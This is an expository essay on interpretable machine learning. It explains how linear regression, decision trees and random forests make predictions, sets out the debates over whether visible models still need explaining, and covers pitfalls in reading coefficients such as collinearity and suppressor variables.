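# Why linear regression, decision trees and random forests still need explanation, and how the influence of their variables is measured

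## How linear regression, decision trees and random forests make predictions

Linear regression, decision trees and random forests are methods of supervised learning, in which a computer fits a rule to past cases with known outcomes and then applies it to new cases. The inputs to the rule, such as a person's age or income, are its variables, often called "features". The fitted rule is the model, and its output for a case is a prediction. The task is called regression if the outcome is a number, such as a rent, and classification if it is a category, such as "repaid" or "defaulted".

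People who rely on a model often want to know which variables influence its predictions, in which direction and by how much. Linear models and single decision trees have a reputation for making this easy to see, because a person can read the whole fitted model. Random forests, which combine hundreds of trees, don't have that reputation. The measures of influence that statisticians have devised all build on how these models turn the values of variables into predictions.

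### Linear regression

A linear model multiplies each variable by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

prediction = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are the values of the variables for one case, and the w's are the weights, or coefficients. The intercept b is the output when every variable equals zero. Suppose a model of monthly spending has an intercept of 300, a weight of 4 on age in years and a weight of 0.2 on monthly income. For a 40-year-old who earns 2,000 a month, it predicts 300 + 160 + 400 = 860. This form has two important properties, which Räz (2024) lists in *ML interpretability*. The terms are added, so the effect of age does not depend on income. Equal steps also have equal effects everywhere, so ten more years add 40 to the prediction whether the person is 20 or 70.

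The weights come from data, usually by the method of least squares. The difference between an observed outcome and the model's prediction for that case is a residual, and least squares picks the intercept and weights that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. Boston University's *Linear Regression*, a course text, illustrates residuals with five points: x runs from 1 to 5, and the outcomes are 3.7, 2.0, 2.1, 0.1 and 1.5. The line 4 − 0.8x passes fairly close to them, with residuals of 0.5, −0.4, 0.5, −0.7 and 1.5, whose squares sum to 3.40. The least-squares line for the same points is 3.77 − 0.63x. Its squared residuals sum to 2.72, and no other straight line does better. (For yes-or-no outcomes, a close relative named logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability.)

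### Decision trees

A decision tree replaces the sum with a chain of tests. Each test sits at a node and compares one variable with a cut point, for example "is age at most 30?". A case starts at the top node, the root, and follows the branch that matches each answer until it reaches a leaf, where there are no more tests. The tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in that leaf or, in classification, their most common class. The tree therefore divides all possible inputs into box-shaped regions and gives every case in a region the same prediction.

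The usual way to grow a tree is recursive partitioning. The best-known version is CART, short for classification and regression trees, which Leo Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984. It begins with all the training cases at the root and tries every variable and every cut point. A cut is good if the two groups it produces are each more uniform in outcome than the group it divided. The measure of non-uniformity is impurity, and scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the guide to a widely used software library, gives the standard formulas. For numerical outcomes the impurity H of a node with n cases is the variance, the average squared distance from the node's mean outcome ȳ:

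H = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

For categories, a common choice is the Gini index, where pₖ is the share of the node's cases that belong to class k:

H = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

With two classes the Gini index is 0.5 for an even mix, 0.18 for a nine-to-one mix and 0 for a pure node. Entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, is an alternative that behaves in much the same way. Whatever the measure, the value of a cut is the impurity of the node minus the impurity of its two branches, with each branch weighted by its share of the cases:

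reduction = H − (n₁/n)H₁ − (n₂/n)H₂

The algorithm keeps the cut with the largest reduction, then repeats the search inside each branch.

The five points from the regression example show the search at work. Their variance is 1.34. There is only one variable, and any two cuts within the same gap sort the training cases identically, so the algorithm has four cuts to compare:

| Cut | Mean outcome at or below the cut | Mean outcome above the cut | Weighted variance of the branches | Reduction |
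|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 1.5 | 3.70 | 1.43 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| x ≤ 2.5 | 2.85 | 1.23 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| x ≤ 3.5 | 2.60 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| x ≤ 4.5 | 1.98 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 0.04 |

The algorithm chooses the first cut, which puts a single point in its own leaf. If nothing stopped it, the algorithm would keep splitting until every point had its own leaf. The tree would then reproduce all five outcomes perfectly, including random noise, but would probably predict a sixth poorly. This is called overfitting. To limit it, users set stopping rules. *Binary recursive partitioning with CART*, a textbook chapter, lists the usual ones: a maximum depth, a minimum number of cases in a node before the algorithm may split it, or a minimum improvement in fit. These rules affect the tree's shape as well as its size. For example, requiring at least two cases in each leaf would rule out the first cut, and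 the algorithm would split at 3.5 instead.

The other remedy is to grow a large tree and prune it afterwards. Cost-complexity pruning looks for the subtree that minimises

R(T) + α × (number of leaves)

where R(T) is the remaining impurity of the leaves, weighted by their share of the cases, and α is a price per leaf that the user chooses. In the example, a tree with the single cut at 1.5 has two leaves and a remaining impurity of 0.51, against one leaf and 1.34 for no tree at all. The cut therefore survives as long as α is below 0.83.

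Recursive partitioning is greedy, meaning that it makes the best cut available at each step and never revisits it. *Decision trees* (2023), a review of four decades of research, notes that none of the usual impurity measures guarantees the shortest tree. Finding the smallest tree that fits a dataset perfectly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large dataset. Greedy growth is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If the first of the five outcomes were 3.4 instead of 3.7, the algorithm would choose the cut at 3.5 for the root, and everything below it would change too.

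### Random forests

A random forest uses that instability to grow many different trees, then pools their predictions so that some of their errors cancel. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) sets out the standard method, which uses two sources of randomness to make the trees differ.

The first is the bootstrap sample. For each tree, the algorithm draws a new sample of n cases at random, with replacement, from the n cases in the training set. Some cases are drawn several times and others not at all. A sample from the five points might consist of points 1, 1, 3, 4 and 4, so that tree would be grown without points 2 and 5.

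The algorithm also uses randomness at each node, where it picks a small random subset of the variables and searches only those for the best cut. It draws a new subset at the next node. For a dataset on German credit applicants with 24 variables, Breiman tried subsets of one and five. Without this step, a strong predictor would tend to be the first split in nearly every tree, and the trees would make similar mistakes. Breiman grows the trees to full size without pruning, since pooling their predictions removes much of the overfitting.

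To predict a number, the forest averages the outputs of its trees. To predict a category in Breiman's version, each tree votes for one class, and the forest predicts the class with the most votes. According to scikit-learn's *Ensemble methods*, the library instead averages the class probabilities in the leaves, which can give a different result. If three trees give "default" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the vote is two to one for "no default", but the average is 0.57, so scikit-learn predicts "default".

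How much pooling helps depends on how alike the trees' errors are. For regression, Breiman proved that the mean squared error of a forest with very many trees is at most the average error of its trees multiplied by the correlation between their residuals, provided the trees' predictions are right on average. With a correlation of 0.5, the forest's error is at most half the trees' average error. In classification, a forest of 100 trees misclassified 3.5% of cases on a letter-recognition dataset with 26 classes, while its individual trees misclassified 19.8%. On the German credit data, the forest misclassified 24.4% and the individual trees 33.3%. These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit of using a forest, because its trees are unpruned and deliberately randomised, and a single tree grown with care might beat them.

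Each tree grows without roughly a third of the training cases, because the chance that a given case is absent from a bootstrap sample of n draws from n cases is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 0.37 as n grows. These out-of-bag cases can serve as test data for that tree. The algorithm makes an out-of-bag prediction for a case by pooling only the trees whose samples lacked it, about 110 trees in a forest of 300. Comparing these predictions with the known outcomes gives an error estimate without a separate test set. Breiman noted that this estimate tends to be too high until the forest is large enough that more trees no longer reduce the error, because each out-of-bag prediction uses only about a third of the trees. *RFX* (2025), which describes a forest program for graphics processors, is less careful and calls the estimate unbiased.

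### One function, two trees

A small example can show the difference between what a model computes and how it is laid out. In this example, the score is 80 when conditions A and B both hold, and 0 otherwise. The four combinations of A and B are equally common, so the average score is 20. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses a function of this kind, with fever and cough as the conditions and disease risk as the score.

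Two different trees can represent a function that equals 80 when conditions A and B both hold and 0 otherwise. Tree 1 tests A at the root. If A does not hold, the case goes to a leaf with the value 0. If A holds, the case goes to a second node, which tests B and leads to 80 if B holds and 0 if it does not. Tree 2 has the same shape but tests B at the root and A at the second node.

| A holds | B holds | Path in Tree 1 | Path in Tree 2 | Score from both trees |
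|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | A no | B no | 0 |
| no | yes | A no | B yes, A no | 0 |
| yes | no | A yes, B no | B no | 0 |
| yes | yes | A yes, B yes | B yes, A yes | 80 |

The table covers every possible input, so it proves that the trees compute the same function and that no test could tell them apart by their outputs. Different trees can also compute the same function when there are more than two variables, and *Decision trees* opens its account of the subject with two such trees for a function of three variables.

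The data also give no reason to prefer either tree. At the root, a cut on A leaves one branch with only zeros and another with an even mix of zeros and 80s, and a cut on B does the same. Both cuts reduce impurity by the same amount, so the choice depends on the software's rule for ties or, in a real sample, on a few extra cases on one side. A random forest that tried one variable at each node would start about half its trees with A and half with B. A plain weighted sum of A and B cannot reproduce the table, because it gives A the same effect in every case, whereas A adds 80 to the score when B holds and nothing otherwise.

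Anyone can check either tree by eye, and linear models and small trees are called "interpretable" because they can be read in this way. In a linear model, as Räz explains, the weights translate directly into the behaviour of the function. In a small tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests describes each region and its value. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough to make a model interpretable.

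## Seeing a model's parts versus explaining what it does

On one view, a model that people can read needs no further explanation. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) takes this position on decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression, whose transparency is supposed to make additional methods unnecessary. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a survey of systems that explain their own behaviour, accepts that decision trees are interpretable but denies that this alone makes them self-explainable. The argument for the second view has four steps:

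1. Every part of the model is visible.
2. A person can therefore compute the model's output for any case.
3. Computing an output does not show which variables matter, what would change the output or how the model behaves for other cases.
4. A fully visible model can therefore still need explanation.

The argument depends on the distinction between transparency and explanation. A model is transparent if a person can read its structure and fitted parameters. An explanation answers a specific question about the model's behaviour, such as why it gave a particular output. Tree 1 from the two-condition example is transparent. When both conditions hold, its score of 80 is 60 points above the average, and a reader can follow the path to that leaf in two steps without learning how much of those 60 points to credit to A.

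Many commercial models can't be inspected because their owners keep them secret. A published model still raises the questions of whether a person can actually compute any given output and how much they would learn by doing so.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. (A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum and transforms the result.) Lipton uses "transparency" to mean an understanding of how a model works, and divides it into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

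A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The spending model with two variables passes easily. A linear model with 10,000 variables requires 10,000 multiplications, which few people would finish. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human abilities are too limited for this to make much difference. By this standard, linear models and decision trees are not automatically interpretable, and a compact neural network may be easier to work through than a very deep tree.

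Trees complicate the standard because the work needed for one prediction grows much more slowly than the tree. If every path has 20 tests, the tree has 2²⁰ leaves, or about a million. A person can run a case through it by answering 20 questions but can't keep the whole tree in mind. Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two versions, one based on the size of the model and the other on the length of a single calculation. A person can do the single calculation for a huge tree and still have seen almost none of its behaviour.

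Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning. A node that tests whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150 meets this requirement, but a weight on an anonymised or heavily processed variable does not. Lipton points out that linear models often need heavily processed variables to match the accuracy of neural networks, which can work with nearly raw data. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes linear models as self-explainable but adds that interpreting them is complicated in most practical settings. For example, if the inputs are the pixels of an image, a single pixel gives no relevant clue to the model's decision.

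Even a weight with a plain meaning can change depending on which other variables are in the model. In Lipton's example, vaccination might have a positive or a negative weight in a model of flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes variables for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. Linear models have their clearest advantage here, because their training provably converges to a unique solution (as long as no variable is an exact combination of the others), while deep neural networks have no comparable guarantee. But someone can know that the weights are the only solution without knowing what the finished model does with a particular case.

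Lipton concludes that people who call a model interpretable should specify which sense they mean.

### Räz on grasping the function

Räz accepts many of these points but draws a less sceptical conclusion. Räz examines functional interpretability, the degree to which people understand the function that a trained model computes. This excludes how training produced the model and whether the model represents the world accurately. People understand a function to the extent that they can, for example, infer how a change in the input would change the output, or anticipate the general pattern without calculating. That is a higher standard than simulatability, because someone can follow every step of a calculation correctly, like a clerk filling in a long form, and may still have no idea what pattern the steps produce.

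According to Räz, people grasp linear models and trees in different ways. They grasp a linear model through the form of its equation. Since equal changes in a variable always have equal effects on the prediction, they can infer the model's behaviour everywhere from its behaviour at one point.

This inference does not work for trees. A tree divides the possible inputs into regions, and the output in one region gives no information about the output in another. Someone who tried Tree 1 only on cases where A does not hold would wrongly conclude that B is irrelevant. To understand a tree, a reader therefore has to start with the whole partition and then look up the value in each region.

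The partition can also hide a simple pattern. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of two classes separated by the diagonal line y = x. Since each test in a standard tree involves only one variable, the tree can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. If the cases are spread evenly over a square, a staircase of 50 equal steps that touches the diagonal at the corner of each step misclassifies 1% of them. Each rule in such a tree is readable, but a person reading them may not easily notice that together they approximate a comparison of two numbers.

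Räz treats interpretability as a matter of degree. It decreases as a model gets larger, uses more variables, and has less linear effects and more complex interactions between variables. On this view, the linear model with 10,000 variables is hard to grasp because it has so many variables, and that would make any kind of model harder to grasp. A tree with few splits can still be easy to grasp when the dataset has thousands of variables, because the reader can ignore the variables the tree never tests. Räz sets aside the flu example as a separate problem, because it concerns what people can learn about the world from a model.

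This is a good reply to Lipton for small models, and it limits the argument that visible models need explanation. Someone who understands the form of the spending equation has learned far more than one output, because they know the direction and size of both effects and that these are the same for everyone.

### From calculations to explanations

A person with full access can also run as many calculations as they like. To find out what the spending model would predict if the 40-year-old were 50, they just change the age and compute again. In the two-condition example, four such calculations give complete information about the function. There are still two obstacles to turning this information into an explanation.

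The first obstacle is the amount of computation, since twenty yes-or-no variables already have 1,048,576 combinations. Shortcuts exist for some questions and some models, but *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that some questions can become computationally intractable when a model combines as few as two linear models.

The other obstacle is that some questions have no answer until someone defines their terms. "How important is A?" could mean how much worse the predictions would be without A, or how much the score changes on average when A changes. More calculation won't reveal which one a person means. Each measure of influence defines importance differently, so two measures can disagree about the same function even when both are calculated correctly.

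Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, add that explaining every part of a model does not explain how the parts combine. If one part computes a risk from age and another a risk from blood pressure, a reader still needs to know whether the model adds the two or multiplies them. A linear model always adds them. "These effects add up" is a useful explanation when there are five variables, but with 10,000 it is still true and does not help anyone see which variables matter or why a prediction is high. Merry and colleagues think such a model might become explainable if its variables fall into meaningful groups, such as lifestyle factors and medications. Otherwise, a person can understand each coefficient and still not understand the model as a whole.

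In a decision tree, exactly one path applies to any case, and the prediction is the value at the end of that path. Some consider trees easier to explain than linear regression for this reason, but the same description of a tree with a million leaves would be no more informative than saying that a regression adds up 10,000 effects.

Merry and colleagues also distinguish a model that is explainable from one that somebody has explained. To show the difference, they wrote an explanation of PREDICT, a published formula that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use to estimate the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The formula has 12 variables and three interaction terms. The explanation consists of 12 statements about single variables (each extra year of age, for instance, raises the risk by about 7–8%), four about groups of variables and one about the whole formula. The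 example shows that even a published formula of modest size still needs explaining, though they wrote the explanation for academics who know predictive models and did not test whether it helped anyone.

### Rudin's case for models that explain themselves

The best-known defence of readable models is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin criticises the common practice of building a black box and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. By "black box" Rudin means a model that is secret or too complicated for people to understand. An interpretable model doesn't need a second model because it supplies its own explanation, and that explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes.

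Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box cannot be perfectly faithful, because one that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and users have reason to distrust both it and the black box. Even an explanation that closely matches the black box's predictions may use different variables.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that they depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a linear model might capture only part of their effect and attribute the rest to race. Rudin considers it entirely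 possible that COMPAS depends on race only through age and criminal history.

An explanation may also leave out too much. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, can look almost the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". They show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them.

Complexity also causes practical problems. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, and if 1% of entries contain a typing error, more than half of all forms will have at least one. Judges who want to consider another factor, such as the seriousness of the current crime, can't easily tell whether the score already includes it.

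Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models must be less accurate, reporting that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tables of meaningful variables. For example, a list of three rules that the CORELS algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida, predicts arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. This does not hold for every dataset. In the bike-rental example in SLDS LMU's lecture slides *Inherently Interpretable Models*, a random forest had a typical error of 653 rentals, compared with 800 for a linear model and 982 for a single tree.

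Rudin is right about faithfulness. A person who reads the actual model does not have to worry that a second model misrepresents it. But reading the model does not answer every question about it, as the CORELS list itself shows:

1. Predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20.
2. Otherwise, predict arrest for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences.
3. Otherwise, predict arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences.
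4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 19-year-old man with five prior offences would get the same prediction whatever his age and sex, because his offences are enough by themselves. If he were 40, for example, the third rule would lead to that prediction. The first rule applies to him, though, so his age and sex appear to be the reason. A reader can discover from the list that his offences are enough, but only by considering the third rule, which was not used for his prediction.

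In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) use this kind of case as a general reply to Rudin. They ask whether a person can, just by looking at a model, find a set of input values that guarantees the prediction and includes no unnecessary ones. In one of their rule lists, a natural method picks out three variables, but two are enough because a later rule would have produced the same class. They report similar redundancy in the paths of decision trees, and prove that deciding whether any change in the inputs would alter a rule list's prediction is NP-complete. They still see good reasons to use such models, including that software can usually compute exact answers from them quickly.

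Part of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". Rudin uses it for a second model that is supposed to replicate the first, and an incomplete replica must sometimes be wrong. But an explanation that answers a narrower question can be right in every case. For example, "If A does not hold, the score is 0" is always true of both trees, although it leaves out the rest of the function. Rudin suggests calling many so-called explanations "summaries of predictions". This is a reasonable name for several measures of influence, though even an accurate summary can mislead people who take it for the whole model.

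Rudin also criticizes some models that look readable. People can handle only about seven items at once, and Rudin complains that greedy methods such as CART may use 200 conditions when five would predict equally well.

### The questions that need answers

Which explanation a model needs depends on what people ask about it. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled questions that users might ask about an AI system and discussed them with 20 design practitioners at IBM. Six of their nine categories concern the model's behaviour: how it works overall, why it made this prediction, why it did not make another, what would happen if an input changed, which changes would produce a different prediction, and which changes would leave the prediction the same. (The other three concern the training data, the form of the output and the model's performance.)

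Liao and colleagues then matched explanation methods to the questions, and no method covered them all. For example, they listed a decision tree that approximates a model as a possible answer to "how", "why", "why not" and "what if", but not to questions about which changes would alter or preserve a prediction. Their list of questions is also incomplete, since *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found further needs when people worked with an actual system.

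Four questions cover most of what people want to know about the influence of variables. Each has its own kind of answer:

| Question | In the two-condition example | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which variables matter most overall? | Does A matter more than B across all cases? | Importance: one score per variable, usually without a sign |
| How much did each variable add to this prediction? | When both conditions hold, how much of the 60 points above average is due to A? | Contribution: a signed share of one prediction |
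| In which direction does a variable push the output, and with what shape? | Does A always raise the score, and always by the same amount? | Effect curve: a plot of the output as one variable changes |
| Which values are enough to fix the output? | If A does not hold, can B still change the score? | Sufficient reason: a set of values that guarantees the prediction |

The equation of a linear model with a few variables immediately shows the direction and shape of each variable's relationship to the prediction. In a small tree, a careful reader can work out which values are enough to determine a prediction. Neither model provides a ranking of its variables or a division of a single prediction among them, because both depend on how one chooses to define a variable's importance or contribution.

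### The same distinction in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, also distinguish seeing a model's parts from understanding what it does. They use the term "mechanistic transparency" for an understanding of a program's internal structure that covers its behaviour on any input. A small decision tree is a standard example of a program that can be understood this way. A large tree may not be, even though anyone can follow a single path through it.

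Daniel Filan proposed mechanistic transparency as a goal for neural networks in a 2018 post. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a later forum post, describes this as roughly turning a trained network into readable pseudocode. It also proposes a variant of Lipton's simulatability, in which the test is whether a person could run an algorithm with a pen and blank paper after studying it for a few hours. People can do this with some search procedures for playing games, because they can learn the method, but not with a neural network, because they would have to memorise its weights. Commenters objected that nobody could remember all the questions in a large decision tree either, and one concluded that large trees and neural networks are both uninterpretable. The post's author agreed that large trees are much less interpretable than small ones.

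John Wentworth makes a different objection in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. A diagram in which "rain" and "sprinkler" lead to "wet sidewalk" looks easy to interpret because of its labels, but they play no part in the calculations. If random strings replaced them, the model would behave the same way, but people would no longer know what it was about. For Wentworth, interpreting a model means connecting its parts to things in the world, and a label does not prove that the connection exists. A commenter replied that the title goes too far, because a model with five unlabelled parameters is easier to interpret than one with 5,000, though the difference between a trillion and a quadrillion hardly matters.

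The objection is weaker for regression and trees than for models with unobserved internal quantities. The label "age" in a tree refers to a recorded column of data, so it is as reliable as the records. The four questions about influence also don't depend on labels, because renaming A and B would not change how much either affects the score.

Neural networks are the clearest case of models whose parts can be seen but whose behavior is hard to explain. Developers can inspect every weight, but according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), they almost never understand the mechanisms a network has learned, because they design only the training process.

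Even a small model can be hard to explain. Merry and colleagues describe a network with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output. Its 336 weights would fit on a page, but every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so nothing indicates which groups of connections do a meaningful job together. There are about 10¹⁰¹ possible groups, too many to check one by one, though a cleverer search might still succeed.

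Researchers have explained some small networks. Sharkey and colleagues cite one that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, whereas people would do such sums by carrying. Researchers could have read every weight from the start, but they understood the method only in retrospect.

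## What a regression coefficient does and does not tell

A coefficient in a linear model is the change in the prediction when one variable rises by one unit and all the others stay the same. The spending model has a coefficient of 4 for age and 0.2 for monthly income. If two people have the same income and one is a year older, the model predicts that the older one spends 4 more a month.

A regression coefficient gives the change in the prediction per unit of its variable when the other variables stay the same, so sorting the weights does not reliably rank variables by their contribution. Many readers take coefficients to mean more than this. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark study, counts linear models as interpretable partly because the "magnitude and sign directly indicate contribution".

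Readers of a regression coefficient can easily forget that it assumes the other variables stay the same. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) built a model of New York apartment prices with eight variables, in which the total number of rooms has a negative weight. The model also includes floor area, bedrooms and bathrooms, so the weight means that if two apartments match on all the other variables, the model predicts a lower price for the one with more rooms. It does not mean that big apartments are cheap. The researchers thought that participants in their experiments might have mistaken the negative weight for an error.

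A coefficient also describes the fitted model, which may differ from the process that produced the data. For the two-condition example, least squares gives

score = −20 + 40A + 40B

where A and B equal 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. This model predicts −20 when neither condition holds, 20 when one does and 60 when both do. The weight of 40 is the average of A's two real effects, 80 and 0, and is wrong for every single case.

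### Units and standardising

Suppose a model of body weight in kilograms has a coefficient of 0.9 per centimetre of height and 2 per daily sugary drink. Judged by the size of the coefficients, drinks matter more than height. If someone records height in metres instead, its coefficient becomes 90 and height appears to matter more, although every prediction is the same as before.

Researchers usually address this by standardising, which means measuring each variable in standard deviations. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and shows how widely the values spread. Standardising multiplies each coefficient by the standard deviation of its variable. If heights have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, or 0.1 metres, the standardised coefficient for height is 9 in both versions of the model. If drinks have a standard deviation of 1.5, their standardised coefficient is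 3. Many researchers also divide by the standard deviation of the outcome, which gives beta weights. According to *A hybrid econometric-machine learning approach for relative importance analysis* (2018), these are the most common way to rank the variables in a regression.

Standardising removes the effect of the unit but makes the ranking depend on the group of people. In a town where age has a standard deviation of 15 years and income one of 800, the spending model's standardised coefficients are 60 for age and 160 for income. In a company where ages vary as much but incomes have a standard deviation of only 200, they are 60 for age and 40 for income. The ranking is reversed, although the equation is the same. This is reasonable if the question is which variable accounts for more of the differences within a group, but the answer then describes the group as well as the model.

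A standardised coefficient also depends on how common a condition is. If a medical condition adds 100 to a prediction and half of all people have it, its standardised coefficient is 50. If only 1% of people have it, the coefficient drops to about 10, though the condition still adds 100 to the prediction for anyone who has it.

### Near-duplicate variables

Standardising does not help when two variables carry almost the same information. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are two measurements of the same quantity and are always equal. A model with weights of 2 and 0 then makes the same predictions as one with weights of 1 and 1, or 100 and −98. Because any two weights that sum to 2 give the same predictions, the data can determine the sum but not how to divide it between the variables.

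In practice, two measurements usually differ a little, and least squares then has a unique solution. But the solution rests entirely on the small differences. Imagine four cases in which x₁ is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and x₂ is 1, 2, 3 and 4.1. The first three outcomes are 2, 4 and 6. The weights then depend on the outcome of the fourth case:

| Outcome of the fourth case | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | Prediction when both equal 5 | Prediction when x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 6 |
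|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 8.1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 8.2 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 9.0 | −8 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Changing one outcome by 0.2 moves all the weight from one variable to the other, and changing it by 1 makes a weight negative. The predictions barely differ when the two measurements agree, as they do in nearly all the data. A model can therefore predict well while its individual weights, and even their signs, are close to arbitrary.

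Statistical software reports very large standard errors for such weights, which is some warning. Ridge regression makes the weights much more stable by adding a penalty on the sum of their squares. That sum is 4 for weights of 2 and 0 but only 2 for weights of 1 and 1, so ridge regression divides the weight about equally between the two variables. The even split comes from the penalty and is not evidence that the variables matter equally.

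### Suppressor variables

A variable can also have a large weight without being related to the outcome. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain how this happens with two sensors. Sensor 1 records a brain signal together with noise from the heartbeat, while sensor 2 records only the heartbeat:

x₁ = signal + noise

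x₂ = noise

The signal is exactly x₁ − x₂, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Sensor 2 contains none of the signal, but a person who judged by the size of the weights would conclude that the signal is equally present at both sensors. Variables like x₂ are called suppressors because they improve a prediction by removing noise from another variable. Haufe and colleagues worry that a surgeon who relies on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

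A suppressor can even have a larger weight than the informative variable. In another of their examples, x₁ has a correlation of 0.83 with the class to be predicted, while x₂ has a correlation of 0.04, which is due to chance. The best linear model gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class. The weight of x₂ is larger partly because x₂ varies much less than x₁. With standardised variables, x₂ still has about 0.43 times the weight of x₁.

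How large the weight becomes depends on the noise. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, analyse a general case in which only x₁ contains the signal and both variables contain noise. The ratio of the best weights is

w₂/w₁ = −c × s₁/s₂

where c is the correlation between the noise in x₁ and the noise in x₂, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. If the noise is unrelated, c is zero and x₂ gets no weight. If c is 0.1 and the noise is equally strong in both, x₂ gets a tenth of the weight of x₁, with the opposite sign. Suppressors are therefore a serious problem only when variables share a good deal of irrelevant variation.

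This can easily happen with medical data. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model has to correct for age to detect an unusually high reading. If normal pressure rises by half a unit per year, the model might give blood pressure a weight of 1 and age a weight of −0.5. A reader could take the negative weight to mean that older people have a lower risk, although risk does not depend on age. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a similar example with a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes.

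The same mechanism complicates checks for discrimination. A non-zero weight on sex in a hiring model does not alone show whether the model favours one sex or corrects a test score that is systematically higher for one sex for reasons unrelated to job performance. In the second case, removing sex from the model could make its output depend on sex more than before.

Such examples show that a variable with a large weight need not be related to the outcome. *Scrutinizing XAI* goes too far in concluding that they refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. The weight of −1 on the second sensor correctly describes the function, because the output falls by one if x₂ rises by one and x₁ stays the same. Leaving x₂ out would also make the predictions worse. Räz's account of interpretability concerns only the function, so the examples do not refute it, but many people who read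 coefficients want to know about the world.

Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy for those people in 2013. They replace the weight with the covariance between each variable and the model's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. In the sensor example, the output is the signal, which varies with x₁ but not with x₂, so x₂ gets a score of zero. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) confirms that the method gives suppressors no importance in a two-variable classification problem of this kind.

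*A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out a drawback of this remedy. The covariances depend on the weights only through the predictions, and models with very different weights can make similar predictions. Some models of brain images, for example, predict well while ignoring large areas of the image. Similarly, if x₁ and x₂ are near-duplicates with weights of 2 and 0, x₂ has no effect on the output, but its covariance with the output is almost the same as that of x₁. Covariances and weights therefore cannot replace each other, because covariances show which variables vary with the output, while weights show which variables would change it.

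### Dividing the explained variance

Another way to measure importance is to ask how much of the variation in the outcome each variable accounts for. The share that the whole model explains is called R². If the variables are uncorrelated, dividing it up is simple, because the variance of the predictions is the sum of the squared standardised coefficients. In the town where these are 60 for age and 160 for income, the variance is 3,600 + 25,600 = 29,200, and income accounts for 88% of it. (Squaring exaggerates the difference. Income's standardised coefficient is 2.7 times as large as age's, but its share of the variance is seven times as large.)

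With correlated variables there is an extra term. For two variables with standardised coefficients a and b and a correlation of r, the variance of the predictions is

a² + b² + 2abr

*Decomposition of Explained Variation in the Linear Mixed Model* (2022) calls the squares "direct contributions" and the last term a "joint contribution". If age and income have a correlation of 0.5, the joint term is 9,600 and the total is 38,800. About a quarter of the variance then belongs to both variables together, and every method of ranking them needs a rule for handling this share.

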